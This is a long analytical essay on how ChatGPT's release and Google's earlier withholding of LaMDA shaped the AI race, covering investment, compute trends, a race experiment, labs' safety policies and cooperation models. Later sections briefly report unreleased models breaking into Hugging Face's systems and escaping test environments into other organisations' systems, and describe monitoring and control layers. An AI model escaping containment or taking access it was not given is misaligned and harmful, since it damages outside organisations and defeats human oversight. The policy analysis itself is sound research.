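In Hassabis's account, the other laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems" when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the release set off a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that nobody can now leave. On this view, capability does little harm while it stays in a laboratory. Companies spent billions on catching up once ChatGPT was popular, which they had not done in response to LaMDA while it was private. Each month without such a product let researchers work with less pressure to hurry. An earlier launch would have started the race sooner, when developers knew even less about making chatbots behave.

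Yet Hassabis also accepts much of the case for release. He told Abram that it is probably better for society to try AI in steps than to have AGI arrive as a shock. He also said that a company can't fully understand its systems until millions of people have tested them, however good its own testing is. He said the technology the public gets is now only about three to six months behind what the laboratories have.

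His regret is also a poor argument for Google's acting alone, because the joint project he wanted, modeled on CERN, would have required all the leading developers to stay out of the market. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, he traced the change to the surprising discovery that transformers could learn language from internet text alone, without acting in the world. That gave AI a commercial use that companies could expand with engineering and money. If he is right, the temptation to launch a chatbot was growing whatever Google decided. He also runs Google's AI work, so it may suit him to say that a competitor started the race.

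Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a critic tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The critic thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, mainly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Another participant thought that total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make the increase 20%.

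Christiano guessed that the release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because this money went more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal. The critic was at least as worried about the number of competitors, because governments would find AI much harder to regulate with both Microsoft and Google fully committed.

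Christiano's low estimate depends partly on an overhang. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because of "a big mismatch" between what people believed language models could do and what they could actually do. In his view, people would have discovered this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and ChatGPT only made that happen sooner. Both sides were guessing, though, before anyone could see how much the companies would spend.

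### Whether an overhang cancels the delay

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) argues that people who warn of overhangs often don't make clear what they are claiming. Some mean that a pause does more harm than good, while others mean only that it does less good than it seems to. A simple calculation shows how much these claims differ.

Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away at the ordinary pace of research, and a race doubles that pace. If the race starts today, the system arrives in five years. If the race starts in 18 months, developers do a year and a half of the work before it begins and finish the remaining eight and a half years' worth in 4.25 years. The system then arrives after 5.75 years, so starting the race 18 months later delays the system by nine months.

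If idle money lets developers jump forward as soon as the race begins, a jump worth six months of ordinary research reduces the delay from nine months to six, and a jump worth 18 months removes it. Only a jump of more than 18 months would make the danger arrive sooner than if nobody had waited. That seems unlikely from idle money alone, because developers would have to get further by waiting and then hurrying than by hurrying all along.

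A surprise could do more damage if it permanently intensified the race. If developers then worked at 2.5 times the ordinary pace, instead of twice, the dangerous system would arrive after 4.9 years despite the wait. So the strongest argument against withholding is about how people react to a shock, for instance by declaring a "code red" and making commitments they can't easily reverse. Even when the date doesn't change, withholding gives society less time to get used to the technology before the dangerous system arrives, which is OpenAI's main objection to a sudden transition.

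### Users, money and progress after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's popularity is the clearest evidence of undiscovered uses. Willison (2023) quotes a report that some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, about 14 times the daily rate implied by that guess. The account of the bet comes from one employee, and an office bet isn't a careful forecast, but Hassabis and Pichai also say they were surprised.

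Google's caution doesn't necessarily explain why ChatGPT's popularity was a surprise. OpenAI had been selling access to its language models for two years and still didn't know how many people would want to talk to one. Most of its customers were developers, who had to write programs or fill in technical settings to use GPT-3, whereas ChatGPT was free and needed only a web browser. OpenAI therefore learned much more about programmers than about everyone else from its limited release, which weakens the theory that any gradual release lets society adjust.

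#### Google's spending

Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Google had raised its annual capital spending, which goes mostly to data centres and their equipment, from about $30 billion to about $180 billion. He offered this as proof that the company takes the future of AI seriously. The increase of $150 billion a year at one company is 15 times the amount that Christiano and his critic were arguing about.

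The timing of Google's spending fits poorly with a sudden release of idle money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024. Spending hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT's launch, and most of the increase came more than two years after it. Data centres take time to plan and build, and Google could move existing chips and staff to chatbots without spending more, so the flat 2023 figure understates its reaction to ChatGPT. But a sixfold rise spread over several years looks more like a response to growing demand from customers.

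Some of the investment also came before ChatGPT's release. Pichai recalls that OpenAI and Microsoft made their deal a couple of months earlier. If he is right, at least one large investor, Microsoft, had already judged the technology's value from what it could see inside OpenAI and from its own products.

Limited chip supplies would have slowed any rush. Jones calculated in 2020 that the chips for GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A single project 100 times larger would have needed roughly a whole quarter's sales, and several at once would have exhausted the supply. By January 2026 a shortage of memory chips was holding the industry back, Hassabis told Semafor (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

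#### Computing power and ability

If ChatGPT had released a large stock of idle resources, the computing power used to train the biggest models should have jumped soon afterwards. In Epoch AI's measurements, it grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with no obvious break in November 2022. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes about three years, far longer than Jones's "months".

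The steady trend may itself have depended on the race. Companies have to spend much more each year to keep training runs growing four- or fivefold annually, and the largest runs were already expensive by 2022. Without ChatGPT, investors might have refused to pay for the next increase, and growth might have slowed.

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. It found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and faster from 2024 onwards. The faster period began more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when developers were also learning to train models to reason at length before answering. That training method could explain the acceleration, but the race may have produced the method sooner by attracting money and staff. METR tested too few models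 from before 2023 to detect a modest change in the trend at the end of 2022.

METR's figures do show one release of stored-up ability. GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, could handle tasks of about half a minute, and GPT-4, released within four months of ChatGPT, about five minutes. That is more than three doublings, or nearly two years of progress on the seven-month trend. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, and spent about seven months testing and preparing it for release, so the race can't have caused that jump in ability, and Google's withholding didn't conceal it.

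Serving the public also uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. Hassabis told Albergotti that companies now have to "balance serving with training", and Albergotti suggests that the commercial success of today's AI may therefore delay whatever comes next. But customers also pay, and their money buys more chips. Pichai's figures suggest that, at Google, this effect has been much larger than the diversion from research, though the figures don't separate chips for research from chips for customers.

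#### Less open research

Google became more secretive about its research as it released AI products more freely. The Washington Post later reported that in February 2023, Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Two years after that, Hassabis told Axios that Google had published almost all of its innovations, including the Transformer, and that this "makes progress go faster". In January 2026, he told Albergotti that commercial pressure prevented companies from sharing some research as openly as before.

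The policy change is better evidence of the race's effect than the trends in computing power, because it came within about three months of ChatGPT's release and Hassabis names commercial pressure as the reason. Its effect on the pace of AI is less certain, and nobody in the article puts a figure on it. Hassabis thinks that secrecy slows progress and that this may be good. People at leading AI companies have told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because researchers change employers so often that their ideas spread anyway.

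The change meant that a different kind of capability was hidden from outsiders. In 2022 an expert could read in detail how Google had built LaMDA but couldn't use it freely. A few years later anyone could use Google's latest models within months, but rivals and independent researchers could learn less about what was coming next. Racing can therefore build up an overhang too, if companies keep their best methods and newest models to themselves while these give them an advantage.

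### If Google had launched in 2021

If Google had opened LaMDA to the public in May 2021, when Pichai demonstrated it on stage, the launch might well have failed. LaMDA had not been trained on human rankings of its replies, and Meta's attempts the following year show that releasing a large language model isn't enough to start a boom. Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to the American public in August 2022, and no rush followed. In November it took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints about invented facts. A similar embarrassment for Google might have scared other large companies away from chatbots and delayed the race.

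If the launch had succeeded, the race might have started as much as 18 months earlier and from a lower level of ability. The public would have met a weaker chatbot first and had longer to learn that fluent answers can be false. Schools and legislators would have had more time before GPT-4. Competitors would have had fewer finished models in reserve, so they would probably have needed more than 68 days to respond. These advantages are real, as we would expect from OpenAI's argument.

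The drawback of launching LaMDA would have been a longer race. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, starting 18 months sooner would have brought a dangerous system nine months closer, unless the bigger surprise in 2022 made companies race harder than they would have after a LaMDA launch. Safety researchers would have had less time before commercial pressure set in, though they would also have had real users to learn from. Christiano and his critic both estimated a few weeks, which suggests that nine months may be much too high, but they were estimating the effect of one product launch, not of starting the whole race earlier.

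Much would also have depended on who led the race. In 2022 OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, took the lead, and Google, one of the richest companies in the world, had to catch up. If Google had led from the start, it might have improved LaMDA slowly to protect its advertising revenue. But Microsoft would have found a successful Google chatbot hard to ignore, and OpenAI, which had GPT-3 and a strong belief in larger models, would have had good reason to respond. It's hard to say whether the race would have been less intense.

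Google could also have widened access slowly. AI Test Kitchen was a late step in that direction, but its fixed scenarios gave people little chance to discover that they wanted help with an essay or code. If Google had let a few thousand people use LaMDA freely in 2021, it might have learned more about demand, but at some risk to its reputation, and its competitors might have learned about that demand too.

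### Telling stored-up capability from ordinary demand

A boom caused by an overhang looks at first like one caused by demand for a useful new product. In both, a product becomes popular, competitors copy it and investment rises. But the burst of progress from an overhang should fade after a year or two, as the stock of idle money or hidden models runs out, whereas demand can keep growing for as long as the products keep getting better.

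By this test, Google's quick response to ChatGPT drew on hidden models, because no company could have trained and tested a chatbot from scratch in 68 days. The later growth in spending looks like a response to demand, since it was still accelerating in 2026, and chips were scarce by then. The test works less well for undiscovered uses, because each new model adds capabilities that nobody has tried yet. A long boom could therefore consist of many small surprises.

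Coding assistants are a useful comparison with chatbots because no company withheld them for long. GitHub began offering one based on OpenAI's models in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and programmers watched such tools improve step by step. Coding still became one of the most contested parts of the industry, although it should have stayed calmer than chat if hidden capability were the main cause of fierce competition. This suggests that gradual release doesn't prevent a race once a product is valuable enough, but the coding race also drew on money and staff that ChatGPT had attracted to AI.

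The most direct evidence would be companies' own budget records. If executives at Google, Microsoft or Meta turned down large training runs in 2021 because they saw no market, and approved the same plans in early 2023, then ChatGPT led them to spend money they had been holding back. If the plans they approved were new and rested on forecasts of paying users, demand is the better explanation. The American antitrust case has already revealed some of Google's internal reasoning about chatbots, but the testimony was mostly about why Google had delayed a product, with little about which training runs it had refused to fund.

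## Why restraint gives way once a rival has released

After ChatGPT's release, Google could prevent less harm by keeping LaMDA private and stood to lose more by doing so, even though LaMDA was no safer than before.

Suppose a company expects its chatbot to earn $100 million a month and cause $150 million a month in harm to other people. It cares about that harm as much as about its own earnings, so it waits. A rival then releases a similar chatbot, and 80% of the people who would have used the first company's product use the rival's instead. By waiting, the company now prevents only the harm from the other 20% of use, about $30 million a month. Even if competition cuts its expected earnings to $60 million, the same standards that led it to wait now favor release.

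The weak point in this reasoning is the 80%. A second product reaches people who would never have tried the first. In May 2024 Google put AI-written answers at the top of ordinary search results, where people saw them without choosing to use a chatbot. One answer recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. A company that wants to launch also has a motive to believe that most of the harm will happen anyway.

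ChatGPT also weakened the other reasons for Google's caution. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, written within days of the release, points out that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation, so Google had little reason to move people away from ordinary search until it found another way to make money. But once a competitor had released a chatbot, waiting for the perfect business model could mean losing the market. TheWrap also expected ChatGPT to take criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and to teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. Lemoine, the dismissed engineer, predicted that Google would "bite the bullet" and release LaMDA if ChatGPT became a real threat.

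All of these reasons weakened at once, so Google's change of course can't tell us which had mattered most.

### From December to March

In mid-December 2022 Dean was still telling staff that Google had to be more conservative than a startup, but managers had already begun to respond to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that month that Pichai had redirected several groups to work on the threat. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up daily management in 2019, returned for meetings about the company's AI plans.

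In January the Times described an internal presentation that listed more than 20 products for release in 2023. Google planned a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. This is the clearest report that Google lowered its standard as well as moving up its timetable.

Outside pressure was growing too. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January, according to Bove, and Pichai promised investors on an earnings call that Google would release its latest AI "very soon". He announced Bard the following week. The next day, 7 February, Microsoft presented a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing.

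Google still drew criticism for its chatbot's mistakes, even though its rivals had released first. In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, after Reuters pointed out the mistake. ChatGPT made similar mistakes every day, but OpenAI was not publicly traded. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's presentation, so we can't attribute the whole loss to Bard's mistake.

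Microsoft's troubles may have helped Google more. In long conversations, Bing's chatbot became hostile or declared its love for users, and in mid-February Microsoft limited each session to five exchanges. Google took a similar precaution with Bard in March.

The Times reported in April that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the March launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates. The waiting list and the earlier trial with selected testers support that reply. But in 2020, according to Nemade, concerns about safety and fairness had prevented even a limited release of Meena.

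Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a sympathetic account of this change when he left Google after about ten years. He told the Times in May 2023 that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, careful not to release something that might cause harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, which threatened Google's main business, so Google hurried to release the same kind of technology. Hinton thought the competition might be impossible to stop.

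Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, which makes his praise of the company more credible. But he was a researcher, and his account doesn't settle why executives had refused earlier launches. It also simplifies the order of events. Google declared its "code red" in December and announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, so it was responding to ChatGPT, which was already on the market, and to what it expected from Microsoft.

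### Falling behind in a laboratory race

Executives rarely explain such decisions candidly, but researchers can watch ordinary people make simpler ones. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

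In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

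Only players who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the race. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who had chosen Unsafe half the time ran half that risk.

The rules gave each player a strong incentive to be slightly less careful than the other. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, she wins outright with less than a 7% risk of a setback, and her expected earnings rise to about 103 units, while the other player gets 8.6. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 27.

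After the first round, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. They chose it 64% of the time in the group with a 10% maximum risk and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

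The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind had the same effect is weaker, despite the paper's title. The paper plots how often trailing players chose Unsafe but gives no overall percentage. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 27% in one statistical model and 34% in another. Only the second result was statistically significant, and barely so. But in the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe, they were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead than if they were behind.

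Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition. The rules encouraged trailing players to take risks, because a setback could hurt them only if they caught up. The bonus at stake was only a few pounds, which makes the players' choices a poor guide to how companies decide whether to release a technology used by millions.

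Still, the private setback is a reasonable stand-in for the reputational damage Google feared. Google's behaviour also changed after a rival's move rather than after any known change in LaMDA's risks, as the experiment would lead us to expect. The experiment is less informative about a catastrophe that would hurt people outside the race, because choices in it could harm only the players.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

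Google had no written rule for what to do if a competitor released a chatbot first. Leading developers now have public safety policies, some of which cover the case where a rival proceeds without equal safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for any model with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields, such as the ability to help a novice create a known biological threat. Models with "Critical" capability also require safeguards during development. But if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information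 to support its claim that it is more protective.

A less conspicuous passage in the framework lets OpenAI's internal safety group consider the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying it on 1 September.

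Anthropic's policy has changed more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required matching safeguards for each level of capability, backed by a commitment to pause. Even then, a footnote added in 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

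In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises to maintain or improve the company's existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the industry alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

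- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

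Neither promise applies if a competitor is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards, which is the situation most like the one Google faced after ChatGPT. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that some safeguards do much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own use of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI, by contrast, specifies what a rival must have done and what OpenAI itself must do before OpenAI relaxes anything.

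#### The case for an exception

Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

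This argument is serious when a company's safety work depends on having the most capable models, because researchers can't test safeguards for a new ability on a model that lacks it. It is less convincing if the company's own presence at the frontier pushes everyone else to go faster. Anthropic also gave up the stronger promise even though it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and reckless rivals continue, has not yet arisen.

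#### How exceptions can spread

Critics worry about what happens when everyone reserves the same right. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company announced it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi responds to Anthropic's change by asking why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with three companies at 9 and a fourth at 3. If the three all followed OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than the careless developer, each could still drop to just above 3, giving up most of its safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it can fail if companies apply it separately. If five companies each decide that adding two percentage points to the risk is not "meaningful", together they could add ten.

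An exception can also make a single lapse recur. Fernández Domingos and Han simulate players who copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. If one begins with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap choices every round until the race ends, even though neither wants to race at all costs. In the simulations, starting with Safe and then copying was the most successful strategy only when the maximum risk was 90%. At 60%, starting with Unsafe and then copying did better.

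But copying can also spread caution. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. Its promise to delay in the two situations could also reward competitors for proving that their models are safe. A policy that depends on rivals is better than no policy, provided the company judges its rivals accurately. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

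### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Restraint doesn't always give way when competitors are close. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next.

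OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many research tasks involving Astra paused until they met a stricter security standard. It also expanded its monitoring of models during research, which used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and made none of these steps conditional on its rivals' actions.

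Google had kept LaMDA private to prevent harms that ChatGPT soon caused as well, so Google had less left to prevent by waiting. The argument that the harm will happen anyway is much weaker for accidents during development, because each developer adds its own risk of one. OpenAI might also face lawsuits and lose the trust of governments and customers if its model attacks another company.

OpenAI's pause was also short and partial. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. By December the company was arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post.

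### Whether waiting is commercially fatal

Google's late start did not ruin it. Alphabet's revenue rose from nearly $283 billion in 2022 to about $307 billion in 2023, when Google was most visibly behind. But investors' doubts lasted well past 2023. On Cheeky Pint, Collison recalled that opinion of Google was still very negative in the spring and summer of 2025, when many people thought chatbots would destroy its search business.

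Pichai conceded on the podcast that Google had fallen behind on the most advanced language models, but said it "had all the capabilities internally". He thinks outsiders probably recognised the recovery with Gemini 2.5, which Google released in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT. Gemini 3 followed in November and led OpenAI to declare its own "code red", three years after Google's. By May 2026, Bloomberg described Alphabet as poised to become the world's biggest company.

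Brin blames Google's lost ground on underinvestment as well as fear of release. A company that builds weaker models can fall behind even if it launches them promptly, so withholding a chatbot explains only part of the loss. More directly because of withholding, Google lost the chance to build habits among early chatbot users and learn from them, and it lost two important researchers, Shazeer and De Freitas. In 2024 Google brought them back in a deal to license technology from the company they had founded. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion.

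Few developers could pay that much to correct a mistake. Google had also been designing its own AI chips for about a decade, and it could put new models into Search, YouTube and Chrome, which already had billions of users. Yet Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) quotes Hassabis explaining that Google merged its two main AI groups in 2023 partly because even Google lacked enough computing power for two frontier projects. He thinks it then took a year to 18 months to reorganise the company so that new models could reach its products quickly.

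Hassabis is proud that Google is again shipping products quickly and taking "calculated risk", while trying to remain rigorous about what it releases. So Google recovered partly by becoming less cautious. Its experience shows that a rich company can survive a long period of restraint, but not that Google could have returned to the front of the field while still holding back.

A smaller company has less time. A startup with $600 million in the bank that spends $50 million a month will run out of money in a year unless it finds customers or new investors. A six-month wait would use half of that time, and a 28-month wait would be impossible without outside funding. Investors may also be less willing to provide that funding once a rival has shown that the product sells.

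Yet Anthropic, then small, survived holding back Claude in 2022 and later raised a great deal of money, including an early $300 million from Google. A small developer can therefore wait some months if its investors are patient. But Anthropic and Google both survived, and a startup that waited, ran out of money and closed would have left much less of a record.

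## Agreements and norms among developers

A developer that holds back alone can only hope that its rivals will follow. With an agreement, it can hold back on condition that they do too, and stop holding back if they break the agreement. An agreement can therefore change what rivals do, provided that the parties discover breaches and respond to them.

Suppose two companies are deciding whether to test a new system carefully or rush it to market. If both are careful, each earns $6 billion. If both rush, accidents drive customers away and each earns $3 billion. If only one rushes, it earns $7 billion and the careful company earns $1 billion. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by rushing, so both rush and earn half what they would have earned if both had been careful.

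A promise to be careful doesn't change these figures unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a company loses $3 billion if it rushes while the other keeps its promise. If every breach is detected, rushing alone earns $4 billion, which is less than the $6 billion from being careful. If only one breach in four is detected, the average penalty is $0.75 billion, and rushing alone still earns more than being careful. The chance of detection has to be above one in three for the penalty to make rushing less profitable. The penalty could be a fine or the business that a company loses once its rival starts rushing too.

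### When companies can rely on each other

Even if detection is certain, each company in this example should be careful only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be careful too. Otherwise the risk of ending up with $1 billion is too great.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they cooperated but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating means developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too, which can include delaying a release. The paper identifies five conditions that make such cooperation more likely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all then at OpenAI, which released ChatGPT three years later.

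One condition is high trust, which in the example means a company's confidence that its rival will be careful. The other four conditions reduce how much trust a company needs. The table changes one payoff at a time by $1 billion, starting from the case where a company needs 50% confidence.

| Condition | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: cooperation benefits everyone | Both careful: $7 billion each, up from $6 billion | 40% |
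| Low exposure: a company loses little if others cheat | Careful while the other rushes: $2 billion, up from $1 billion | 33% |
| Low advantage: cheating gains little | Rushing alone: $3 billion, down from $4 billion | 40% |
| Shared downside: a race hurts everyone | Both rush: $2 billion each, down from $3 billion | 33% |

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners. They also think the competition may have no end point, which should make agreements easier to keep, since a company that cheats this year will face the same rivals next year. But they warn that if AI starts to improve very rapidly, the race becomes more like a game that companies play only once, and the threat of retaliation deters cheating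 much less.

### The chatbot makers of 2022

The companies that had chatbots in 2022 had little trust in each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Google had competed in search for more than a decade with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

Some companies also had more reason than others to want a joint delay. Google had a search business to protect, and Anthropic wanted more time for safety work. OpenAI had no comparable business and believed that releasing AI gradually made the world safer. By agreeing to a delay, it would have given up its best chance of a popular product for something it thought did little good.

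Developers' exposure to a rival's launch varied just as much. Google could survive one, as it later did, but Anthropic was small and lost the early consumer market. The risk developers shared looked small, because rude or mistaken chatbots mainly embarrassed the company that released them. Amodei feared the race itself, but there is little sign that other executives saw it as a shared danger.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nobody knew that a company could gain an enormous advantage by breaking an agreement to wait. Even OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. An agreement would have been easiest to reach then, because the companies didn't know what they would be giving up, but they also saw little need for one.

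A violation of an agreement not to release chatbots would have been easy to detect, because a company can't release a chatbot to the public in secret, but hard to respond to. Google launched Bard within months of ChatGPT's release, but by then ChatGPT had millions of users, and no response from Google could undo the habits they had formed. The agreement would have needed a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from releasing first, and Google had no way to impose one.

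### A bargain with a company that is behind

A bargain can also involve unequal restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a pact between the leader in a dangerous technology and a laggard, in which the laggard forgoes the technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Most of those countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

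Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $40 billion and would have to spend $1 billion to compete. Competing is then worth $3 billion to it on average. If the leader offers it discoveries in medicine or chip design worth $4 billion in exchange for dropping out, the laggard does better by accepting. The leader gains too, because it can spend longer on safety without worrying that this competitor will overtake it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, for example, the winner can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows.

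The pact becomes more expensive as the laggard catches up, since a company with an even chance of winning would want far more than $4 billion. The leader also needs to verify that the laggard has stopped. And useful AI discoveries are hard to share without helping with the forbidden technology. A better way to design chips, for instance, makes training any model cheaper.

Google gave its competitors the benefits of such a pact without asking for anything in return. It published the Transformer and a detailed account of LaMDA, while OpenAI remained free to build and release whatever it liked. Google could not have known in 2017 what the Transformer would lead to, and scientists usually publish without conditions. But by the time Google had a dangerous technology to negotiate over, it had already published much of what it might have offered in exchange.

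### The turn towards joint action in 2026

Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads. The argument served Anthropic's interests, since the company was near the front, but most models of the race partly support it. In Gan's model, for example, a limit adopted by only one of three companies can remove only about a quarter of the risk it would remove if it bound all three.

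More than 1,100 laboratory staff joined the debate with a statement in July. Companies compete hard for these people, so executives have more reason to listen to them than to outside petitioners.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed three steps. First, companies should give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and industry should govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but it could not carry out the other two without others' agreement.

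Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who head the main competing laboratories, all endorsed the call to slow down, according to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026). In January, Hassabis and Amodei had said only that they would probably support a pause if everyone else paused. The September endorsements added OpenAI and Musk's company, xAI, but included no shared limit, starting date or way to check compliance. They may have slightly raised each company's confidence in the others, but they did not reduce the reward for going faster.

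Events that month also made the shared danger more obvious. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives: Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

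- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs

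The executives also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This combines two strategies that Askell and colleagues had recommended seven years earlier: opening AI development to more oversight and giving companies more reason to follow safety standards.

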